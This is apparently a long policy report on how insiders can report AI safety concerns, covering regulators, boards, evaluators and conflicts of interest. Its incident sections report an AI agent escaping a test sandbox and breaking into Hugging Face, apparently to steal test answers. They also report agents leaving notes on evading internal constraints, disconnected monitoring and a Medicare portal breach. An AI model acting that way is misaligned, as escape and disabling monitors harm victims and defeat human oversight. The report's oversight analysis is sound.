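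METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

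The same project revealed a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. METR read a private version of the risk report that the company had published in August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

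The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it alone how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

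Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how AI speeds up its research could help other developers do the same, and faster progress elsewhere might increase the danger that the assessment was meant to measure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had already explained that some safety information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and that it was giving evaluators deep access because it could not publish everything. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive influenced the redactions without seeing what the company removed.

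Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full assessment in November 2026. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne replied that day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish information did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it private.

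US law bases the trade-secret immunity on the same distinction he draws. The distinction also answers most of Anthropic's stated objection, because a confidential copy would not reach other developers unless somebody leaked it. The risk of a leak grows with each recipient, but Anthropic could reduce it by letting a few committee members read the assessment under supervision without keeping a copy.

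Confidential access would not satisfy everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that the study of how humanity might lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. Researchers have no settled way of measuring the risk, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. On this view, other researchers need to see the evidence so they can dispute the methods as well as the conclusion. The argument is stronger for an estimate of how fast research is accelerating than for whether a company finished a test, which a regulator can determine from the records.

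Evaluators can work inside AI companies without large redactions to their reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later subject may have been more sensitive, since anything that explains how a company speeds up its research is valuable to its rivals.

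### The least the evaluator needs to share

In the invented example, the evaluator is concerned because the company published a statement that the team had completed the test, but the team had not. She can report both facts without explaining how the test works or how a model might evade control.

| Recipient | What she sends | What she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The board | The published statement, the internal name of the test, the fact that the team left some runs unfinished, and a request to finish them or correct the safety report | The meeting she attended, quotations from documents that few people could open, and any method of evading control |
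| The Attorney General | The same facts, SB 53's ban on false statements, and a suggestion to request the records of every safety test on the model | The same details, the design of the test, the company's legal advice and copies of files |
| Her own lawyer | Everything she remembers that bears on the concern, including who attended the meeting | Classified information, and copies of company documents until the lawyer has advised her |
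| An independent organisation that is not acting as her lawyer | A general question about how much of a loss-of-control test a team must finish before calling it complete | The company's name, the name of the test and the fact that it stopped |
| The public | Nothing at this stage | Everything that the company has not published |

By asking only the general question, she gets expert advice but does not inform the independent organisation of her concern. If she wants a third party to know as much as the board and the Attorney General, she could send the same account to a nonprofit whose lawyers agree to represent her.

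Her message to the Attorney General could fit in a short paragraph. It would identify the model and the published safety report, quote the sentence about the test, and state that the team had not completed the remaining runs. It would also say how she knew, in terms that applied to all 40 people who knew of the test, and list the records that would confirm her claim. If officials needed to understand the test's design to interpret those records, they could request it from the company or ask her to explain it in confidence.

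## How a report is checked and acted on

In the invented example, the Attorney General's staff have the evaluator's short message about the unfinished test and the safety report that described it as complete. They have to decide whether they have the power to act, how quickly they need to, how much to believe her and where else to look for evidence. If they investigate, they must also decide what to do about the company and what to tell her. A board or an independent third party faces most of the same decisions, though neither needs a breach of the law before it can act.

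### Receipt, jurisdiction and urgency

A report can get lost before anyone assesses it. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the agency's reasons for refusing to pay people who sent it tips, including that the tip never reached the enforcement staff or that they did not use it. A recipient should therefore start by logging the report, giving it to someone who can act on it, and removing anything that identifies the reporter from the copy that other staff will read.

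The evaluator's message alleges a breach of SB 53, so the Attorney General can pursue it. An official at the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) would have to forward the same message or set it aside, because an unfinished test is not a critical safety incident. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the office's secure online portal, where developers and members of the public can confidentially report such incidents. Developers can also use it to submit summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

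Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that different agencies might receive different kinds of safety information, such as a biosecurity agency receiving evidence about biological risks. Reports would then reach people who understand them, but an insider would have to know which agency handles what. Parallel disclosure makes a wrong guess less harmful, since one recipient may be able to pursue a concern that another cannot.

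The evaluator knows of no one in immediate danger, but the public is already using the model. Evidence also becomes harder to obtain with time, which is why the SEC says it wants tips early. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had waited unreasonably long. A regulator can limit the loss of evidence by telling a company to preserve its records before deciding whether to investigate. The demand should cover every safety test on the model to protect the evaluator.

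### Where technical expertise runs short

A non-specialist could tell from the job records whether the team finished the runs. But SB 53 bans only statements that are materially false or misleading, so the case may depend on whether the missing runs mattered, which only someone who understands such tests can judge. If they repeated earlier runs with small variations, the safety report was careless. But if they were the only runs in which the model had a real opportunity to disable its monitoring software, the company had no basis for telling the public that it had tested for this.

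Kolt and colleagues argued that a government body receiving safety information needs technical competence, independence, the authority and resources to respond, and the ability to keep the information secure. They expected that combining all four would take governments considerable time and talent. California has divided the work between an office with lawyers who can sue and an office that coordinates emergency response, and neither office's main job is evaluating AI models.

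*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concluded that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to the report, the state still had to decide how to sort that information by importance. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, a sign that the state is recruiting people who know the field, though one appointment is not enough to form a technical staff.

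Outside specialists can fill some of the gap. Kolt and colleagues wanted independent experts from universities and civil society to receive safety information and advise officials on it. These experts would need expertise the government lacked, very good information security and a habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be exploited. The Attorney General could ask such an expert what the unfinished runs would have added, without revealing who had raised the matter.

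The reporter is another source of expertise. The SEC describes a whistleblower who helped its staff understand complicated transactions between many entities, pointed them to the important witnesses and documents, and helped them prepare subpoenas. The evaluator could do the same through her lawyer, for example by explaining which log shows that a run finished or which configuration file shows what the model could do during it. Without that help, an official might request the wrong records and conclude from them that there was no problem.

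### What the company has already told the government

Officials can begin checking a report by comparing it with what the company has already published or filed. They can do this without contacting the company, which protects the reporter because the company does not learn that anyone is looking. The deadlines for reporting incidents, which Kodama and Chen set out, determine how soon there should be a filing to compare.

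| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
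| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

SB 53's 24-hour reports go to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. An official checking whether a company reported an emergency on time may therefore have to ask several agencies. Both of California's deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can report months after the event and still be on time.

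The Code of Practice also requires companies to update the European AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must include the root cause, the chain of events, and what the company has done or recommends doing in response. An insider who knows that the company has named the wrong cause can give the AI Office a specific statement to check.

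In the evaluator's case, there is no incident report, but the Attorney General's staff can compare the safety report with the company's published safety framework. If the framework promised a complete loss-of-control test before release, stopping the test early may itself have been a violation, separate from the false statement. The staff could also obtain the company's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. If the company relied on the same test for those summaries, one of them might describe the test as partial.

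Such a contradiction would corroborate the evaluator's report with evidence that does not come from the report itself. Agreement between the filings would prove much less, because the company wrote all of them and its staff may have copied the same mistaken sentence from one to the next.

The Code of Practice gives European officials more to compare a report against. It recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before its release, along with adequate computing power and documentation. If an insider claimed that outside testers had only four days, officials could easily check this against the dates on which the company gave the testers access.

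### How far to believe a report

Suppose the Attorney General's staff expect 20 of every 100 reports of this kind to be sound. The evaluator knows the internal name of the test and can list the records that would confirm her account. If 80% of sound reports and 20% of unsound ones contain evidence this good, then 16 of the 20 sound reports contain it, and so do 16 of the 80 unsound ones. The staff should therefore give her report a 50% chance of being sound.

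The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by four, the strength of the evidence, gives 1 to 1. If the staff then find a second, independent piece of evidence that is equally strong, such as a contradictory filing, they multiply by four again and get odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

Suppose the evaluator also sent her account to a nonprofit, which calls the Attorney General to pass on the concern. The nonprofit knows only what she told it and would have called whether or not she was right, so the staff should multiply the odds by one, which leaves their estimate at 50%. If they treated the call as independent evidence, they would wrongly raise the estimate to 80%. If a company director who had received the same message also contacted them, the same mistake would raise it to 94%.

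| What the staff have | Odds that the concern is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only their past experience of such reports | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The evaluator's evidence | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Her evidence, repeated by a nonprofit | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Her evidence and a colleague's account that may be a repetition | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Her evidence and an independent piece of equal strength | 4 to 1 | 80% |

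Parallel disclosure makes false corroboration more likely because several recipients repeating the same account can be mistaken for independent sources. The evaluator can guard against this by telling each recipient who else has her report. Recipients can also ask everyone who raises the concern how they learned of it. A nonprofit's support is further evidence if it has tested the model itself, but not if it only finds her account convincing.

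The 60% in the table applies when a colleague supports the evaluator but there is an even chance that he is merely repeating what she told him. If he is repeating it, he would say the same whether she was right or wrong. If he saw the events himself, his account is as strong as hers. Averaged over both possibilities, the staff have a 90% chance of hearing his support if the concern is sound and a 60% chance if it is not, so they should multiply the odds that it is sound by only 1.5.

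Witnesses who have never spoken to each other can also make the same mistake. If the evaluator had relied on the same job records as the computing engineer, and another team had finished the runs elsewhere, both would be wrong.

Anonymity makes repetition harder to detect. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025 and attributed roughly 12,000 of them to two people. If it had been unable to connect those tips, they might have looked like thousands of separate complaints. A regulator with an anonymous inbox could similarly mistake one insider with three accounts for three different people.

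A recipient can make an inquiry before it is convinced that a report is sound. Suppose a request for records takes two weeks of an official's time, and the office would willingly spend 40 weeks to correct a false safety report of this kind. The request is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the evaluator's report is sound exceeds 2 in 40, or 5%. Even the initial 20% is above that threshold. The extra evidence matters more when the office has to choose between reports or decide whether to accuse the company in court.

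### Investigation, decision and feedback

The Attorney General's staff might begin with the job records for all the safety tests, then read the messages of the people who drafted the safety report and interview the manager who stopped the test. If they find that another team finished the runs, the evaluator was mistaken and the case ends. If no one finished them, the staff need to know what the drafters believed. A drafter who copied "completed" from an old schedule may have acted reasonably and in good faith, which would give the company a defence. If the manager had told the drafters that the test was incomplete, the state would have a much stronger case for a penalty.

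Meanwhile, the board could correct the safety report, perhaps within a day. A regulator that learned of the correction might still investigate the original statement.

The evaluator may hear nothing during the inquiry, because SB 53 sets no deadline for a reply, so she can't tell whether it is slow or has been abandoned. If she assumes it has been abandoned and goes to the press, she may put herself at risk and alert the company while investigators are still collecting the records. A brief message saying that someone is still examining her report would make this less likely without revealing any findings.

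### How established programmes fare

A large volume of tips can strain a regulator's staff. The SEC received about 15,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, excluding those from the two most prolific senders. Spending two weeks on each would have taken nearly 600 officials a full year. About 11% of all tips concerned companies' disclosures and finances, the category that would probably include tips about an AI company misleading its shareholders about safety.

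The agency does not report what share of tips prove sound. It brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, so even if each had begun with a different tip from that year, only about 3% of the 15,000 tips would have led to one. In practice, not every action begins with a tip from the same year, because cases can take years and many start in other ways. The number of actions has also been falling, from 583 in fiscal year 2024 to 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Of those 348, 113 were follow-on proceedings, according to the SEC (2026). These sought to bar or suspend people from parts of the securities industry after a conviction, court order or similar event.

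Payments to whistleblowers, by contrast, rose. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, counted 65 awards worth more than $158 million, up from 48 worth $60 million the year before. But an award comes only after a successful case with penalties above $1 million, so the increase mostly reflects tips from earlier years and is weak evidence of how the agency treats new ones.

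The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a closer model for AI safety, because the reports it receives come from technical staff at a small number of companies and often concern dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 records 261 allegations, each typically containing one to three concerns. The agency substantiated 18% of the concerns about reactors and 39% of those about companies that handle nuclear materials, compared with five-year averages of 22% and 47%.

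As these figures show, a recipient's conclusion depends heavily on its initial estimate of how likely a concern is to be sound. Evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the concern is sound than if it isn't would raise an estimate from 22% to 53%, or from 47% to 78%. No regulator has published a comparable rate for AI, so a recipient has to guess, and its own interests could influence the guess. The nuclear rates are also imperfect guides to how often reporters are right. Investigators may lack the evidence to substantiate a true concern, and a confirmed concern may be trivial. The NRC therefore publishes separate monthly counts of the allegations it substantiated and of those that also led to a regulatory response.

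Workers who reported retaliation fared worst. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation complaints it received in 2024. Most of those that warranted investigation were still open, and an investigation can take up to a year. Only 41% of the complaints from reactor workers contained enough facts to suggest that the employer had punished the worker for raising a safety concern. Of the retaliation complaints that met this standard and had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew after an offer of mediation or an investigation. Some of these workers may have reached a private agreement or found another job, but others may have given up.

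Technical concerns can also wait a long time. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists about 80 allegations at operating reactor sites that the agency had received since January 2022 and was still evaluating in June 2026. The open allegations at the Clinton plant in Illinois came from three calendar years, so the oldest had been waiting for at least roughly 18 months.

The agency also learns from reports it cannot prove individually. It tracks how many reports come from each site's workers, since a sudden increase may mean that they no longer feel able to raise problems with their managers. In 2024, it examined two plants, Saint Lucie and Quad Cities, more closely because of these numbers. It confirmed that the climate in Saint Lucie's operations department discouraged staff from speaking up. A regulator of AI companies could watch for the same pattern, though with only a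 handful of reports a year, it would struggle to distinguish a trend from chance.

If Karl Koch of AIWI was right to expect perhaps dozens of AI whistleblowers worldwide, regulators will not have the SEC's problem of too many reports. California could examine every credible report from a group that small, provided it had staff who understood them.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own safety framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the model was the first OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework called for measures to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging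 safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these measures in place.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release.

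If the framework required the safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating, OpenAI's tests of autonomy would not excuse the lack of safeguards. If OpenAI's reading is right, compliance depends on the tests, which are inconclusive. The company acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

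An insider might know how staff had interpreted the framework before anyone complained, or whether any of the experts had disagreed with the conclusion about autonomy. The Midas Project had only public documents, which don't show how OpenAI reached its decision.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It is unclear whether one followed. Until a court or the state resolves the dispute, other developers have a reason to write vague frameworks, because SB 53 binds them to their promises and vague promises are harder to break.

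### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of an agent powered by two of its models, in an environment that should have had no connection to the internet. The agent escaped through a software vulnerability and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, carrying out more than 17,000 actions, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI did not know that the agent had escaped, and worked out that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states summarised the public reporting of the incident in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 3 August.

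*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California nevertheless said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's list of critical safety incidents helps explain why. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no outsider had stolen the models' parameters. The closest category is a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but escaping through a software flaw does not necessarily involve deception.

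Kolt and colleagues had recommended in 2024 that developers report near misses, meaning harms that could have happened but did not. Such a rule would have covered the escape even if the agent had never reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway and later supported a stricter law. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would not obviously cover a model that disabled its developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else's systems.

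The reporting threshold did not stop other officials from acting. In their letter, the 15 attorneys general argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to halt tests that prompted its models to attempt advanced attacks, and to preserve 11 categories of records, including any complaint or recommendation about additional safeguards for testing. If an employee had warned OpenAI internally, the states could now obtain her warning as evidence. The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation, though the demand gives employees no new legal rights.

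California's Attorney General later subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). A subpoena compels a company to produce evidence and is not a finding that it broke the law. But this one shows insiders that an incident can prompt a state investigation even if it is not on SB 53's list of incidents that companies must report.

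Press reports cited in the letter described earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had been found disconnected during previous tests. Someone at the company presumably knew about these events before July. A report made then would have described no victim or damage, and a recipient without technical staff could easily have given it low priority.

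### The Medicare breach

The Australian government learned even later about an intrusion into one of its own systems. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November, the government was planning tighter rules for AI.

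Those dates do not show whether OpenAI discovered the breach late or discovered it early and delayed telling anyone. A 72-hour deadline that runs from discovery would shorten a delay in reporting but would not lead to earlier discovery, which requires better monitoring.

The reporting rules in California, New York and the EU are not designed to inform a government elsewhere when an AI agent has entered its systems. Under SB 53, incident reports go to Californian officials, who would have had to pass the news on. An employee who knew of the breach in June could have told the Australian authorities directly, though American whistleblower law might not have protected her for contacting a foreign government. Proposals for parallel disclosure usually include the board, a regulator and an independent organisation, but not the victim, who may be best placed to confirm a break-in. Australian officials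 could have checked the portal's own access records for the agent's activity, without having to trust the employee or ask OpenAI.

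## Conflicts of interest among those who report and those who receive

The Australian government had nothing to lose by believing an early report that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal. The usual recipients of a parallel disclosure have more at stake. A board answers for the company's revenue, a regulator may depend on the company's expertise, and an independent third party may need the company's permission to examine anything. The reporter has interests too, such as her shares or her next job. These interests can bias even honest people, because evidence about AI safety is often ambiguous and people tend to resolve ambiguity in their own favour.

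### The board

In the invented example, the board could withdraw the model until the team has finished the test. The company would immediately lose revenue, and directors with shares would lose money themselves, while the danger of leaving the model on sale would fall mostly on strangers. The directors could keep the model on sale without hiding anything, by asking the manager who stopped the test whether the missing runs mattered and accepting his answer.

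OpenAI's directors work under rules meant to keep money out of such decisions. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in exchange for commitments. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) and the list in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contain much the same safety terms:

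- on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests;
- the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- the committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive;
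- within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the foundation's board.

An OpenAI insider who wants to reach the board therefore has good reason to write to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who can act on a report and has no seat on the company's board.

The rules still leave room for financial interests. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on where their loyalties lie, which the company's chief compliance officer helps give. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety decision, so a manager who cut a test short to save money could call that a scheduling decision. The mission is also open to interpretation. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all mention of safety from its mission statement, and a director could sincerely argue that an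 earlier release benefits humanity.

The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a model delay, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, found this encouraging but found no sign that the committee's part-time members had their own staff to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

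The campaign rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions, mainly because of the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity to the evaluation that led to the breach, but advised that there was no need to stop it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this at the time. The breach is weak evidence about motives, since directors who cared only about the mission could also have misjudged the danger or never heard of it. Messages showing what the decision-makers considered would be much better evidence, and an insider is more likely than a campaign group to have seen them.

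Some directors have other business with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by another group of critics in October 2026, put chief executive Sam Altman's personal stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It also pointed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, hold shares.

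In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board and to the safety committee. It described him as an independent voice on the industry's safeguards and said that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions strengthen its governance. The foundation was required to have a second director who serves only the foundation, and it appointed him about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

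Even Kolter and Christiano oversee a charitable foundation whose budget depends on OpenAI's success. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's wealth, which is mostly its stake in the company. If a delayed release reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose more on paper than the $1 billion minimum it had planned to spend in a year. A director who cared only about curing diseases would still have a reason to hope the model was safe.

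### Regulators

California gains from its AI companies. The memorandum records that OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. The memorandum's first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to move them. The Attorney General said he was relying solely on information and assurances from OpenAI. An insider who told his office that managers were bypassing the safety committee would also be reporting that the office's own agreement had failed.

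Despite these interests, the state sued both the foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth before safety and obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

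Political pressure can also encourage a regulator to act. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is elected, and a case against a company that many voters distrust may help him. According to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in his weekly newsletter, writing that the company had "disregarded red flags". Lawyers who have already made that accusation might treat an ambiguous report from an OpenAI insider as confirming it. They would eventually have to persuade a judge, which limits how far they could stretch the evidence, whereas no similar check applies when a regulator quietly drops a sound report.

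Regulators also need people who understand the technology, and many of those people work for AI companies or may do so later. Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 disclosed where they had moved since working on it. Of the 18 writers and advisers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins have joined Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI research, and Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. There is no suggestion that any of them did anything wrong.

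An official who receives a report about a company may hesitate to accuse it if they hope to work there, and may trust a former colleague's explanation too readily if they once worked there. But a former employee also knows which records to demand, and an office that refused to hire such people might have nobody who could interpret the logs of an unfinished test.

Christiano's appointment shows that managing such a conflict can deprive the government of expertise. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. The foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. This keeps him away from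 decisions about OpenAI and its competitors, but the government loses his help with evaluations, one of the subjects he knows best.

Nuclear regulators and banking supervisors manage conflicts of interest partly by moving inspectors between sites or making them wait before they join a company they have examined. Charnock and colleagues considered similar rules for people who assess AI companies. They warned that waiting periods would make recruitment harder and that banning anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude too many people in a small field. They therefore put more weight on disclosing conflicts and managing each one proportionately.

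### Independent third parties

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access to its models. METR, which has assessed several frontier developers, is funded by donations. Its donation page rules out gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, and its *Why donate?* page describes independent funding as one way it keeps its research accurate. On the Effective Altruism Forum, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR had not accepted payment from frontier companies for running evaluations. However, it has accepted access to their models and free use of them for its research.

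METR's rule on donations deals with the most obvious conflict. Its wording on the donation page does not mention investors or former employees who still own shares, though they too could lose money if METR published a damaging assessment. METR has a separate conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove.

Access is harder to replace than money. If one donor leaves, METR can look for another, but only Anthropic can let it examine Anthropic's internal systems. A company that dislikes a report could decline to host the next assessment, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed that a host can also limit what readers see. Evaluators may also want a job at the company one day. METR competes with AI companies for staff, so many of its researchers could plausibly work for one.

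Companies can also influence results by choosing when to invite evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer that decides each time whether to hold an assessment may choose moments when it expects good results. The public could then get too favourable a picture even if every report were accurate. They recommend continuous assessments with terms agreed in advance, under which evaluators control what they write and accept no payment that depends on the result. But evaluators who stay for years may grow close to the staff, so colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings.

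Groups that support insiders have a different conflict. AIWI advises employees who are worried about their companies, campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws, and advises AI companies on their reporting channels. A dramatic case would help the campaign even if the employee would be better off staying silent. AIWI might also be slow to criticise a channel that it helped to design. Ganz and Koch, for example, both advised on the European AI Office's whistleblowing channel.

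AIWI's Third Opinion service limits the first problem because it accepts no confidential information and lets the insider help choose the experts. Lawyers offer stronger protection because they have a professional duty to put the client's interests before any cause. In their guide, Ganz and Koch describe AIWI as an independent non-profit but do not say who funds it. An insider could reasonably ask AIWI about its funding before relying on its advice, as she should with any such organisation.

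### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects outside inspectors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year trial with 473 factories.

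The researchers randomly selected about half of the factories to stop choosing their own auditors. Instead, these factories were assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers also re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Because the trial introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, it can't show how much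 each contributed.

Illinois is about to adopt something close to Gujarat's old system for AI, since SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire its own auditor. The Gujarat trial is a strong warning against that choice. A state could instead charge developers a fee, use the money to pay auditors, and assign an auditor to each developer. California already has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, though it doesn't cover safety tests. If OpenAI plans a major change to its control or mission, the Attorney General can hire experts to review it and bill the foundation.

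Random assignment would work less well for AI because few organisations can assess a frontier model, and companies have good reason to vet anyone who sees their most sensitive systems. If only three evaluators were qualified, a developer would soon know them all, and each would still want its goodwill. Re-checks would be easier in one respect, because with perhaps five large developers, a regulator could have a second team repeat part of every audit, whereas the Gujarat researchers had to rely on a sample.

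The results of a re-check also have to be comparable. A second engineer can measure the same chimney against the same legal limit, and a second evaluator could confirm from job records whether a team finished a test, which is the main question in the invented example. But two competent, unbiased evaluators might disagree about whether a model is likely to evade human control. The trial's findings therefore apply best to audits of whether companies did what they said, and much less well to judgements about how dangerous a model is.

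### The reporter

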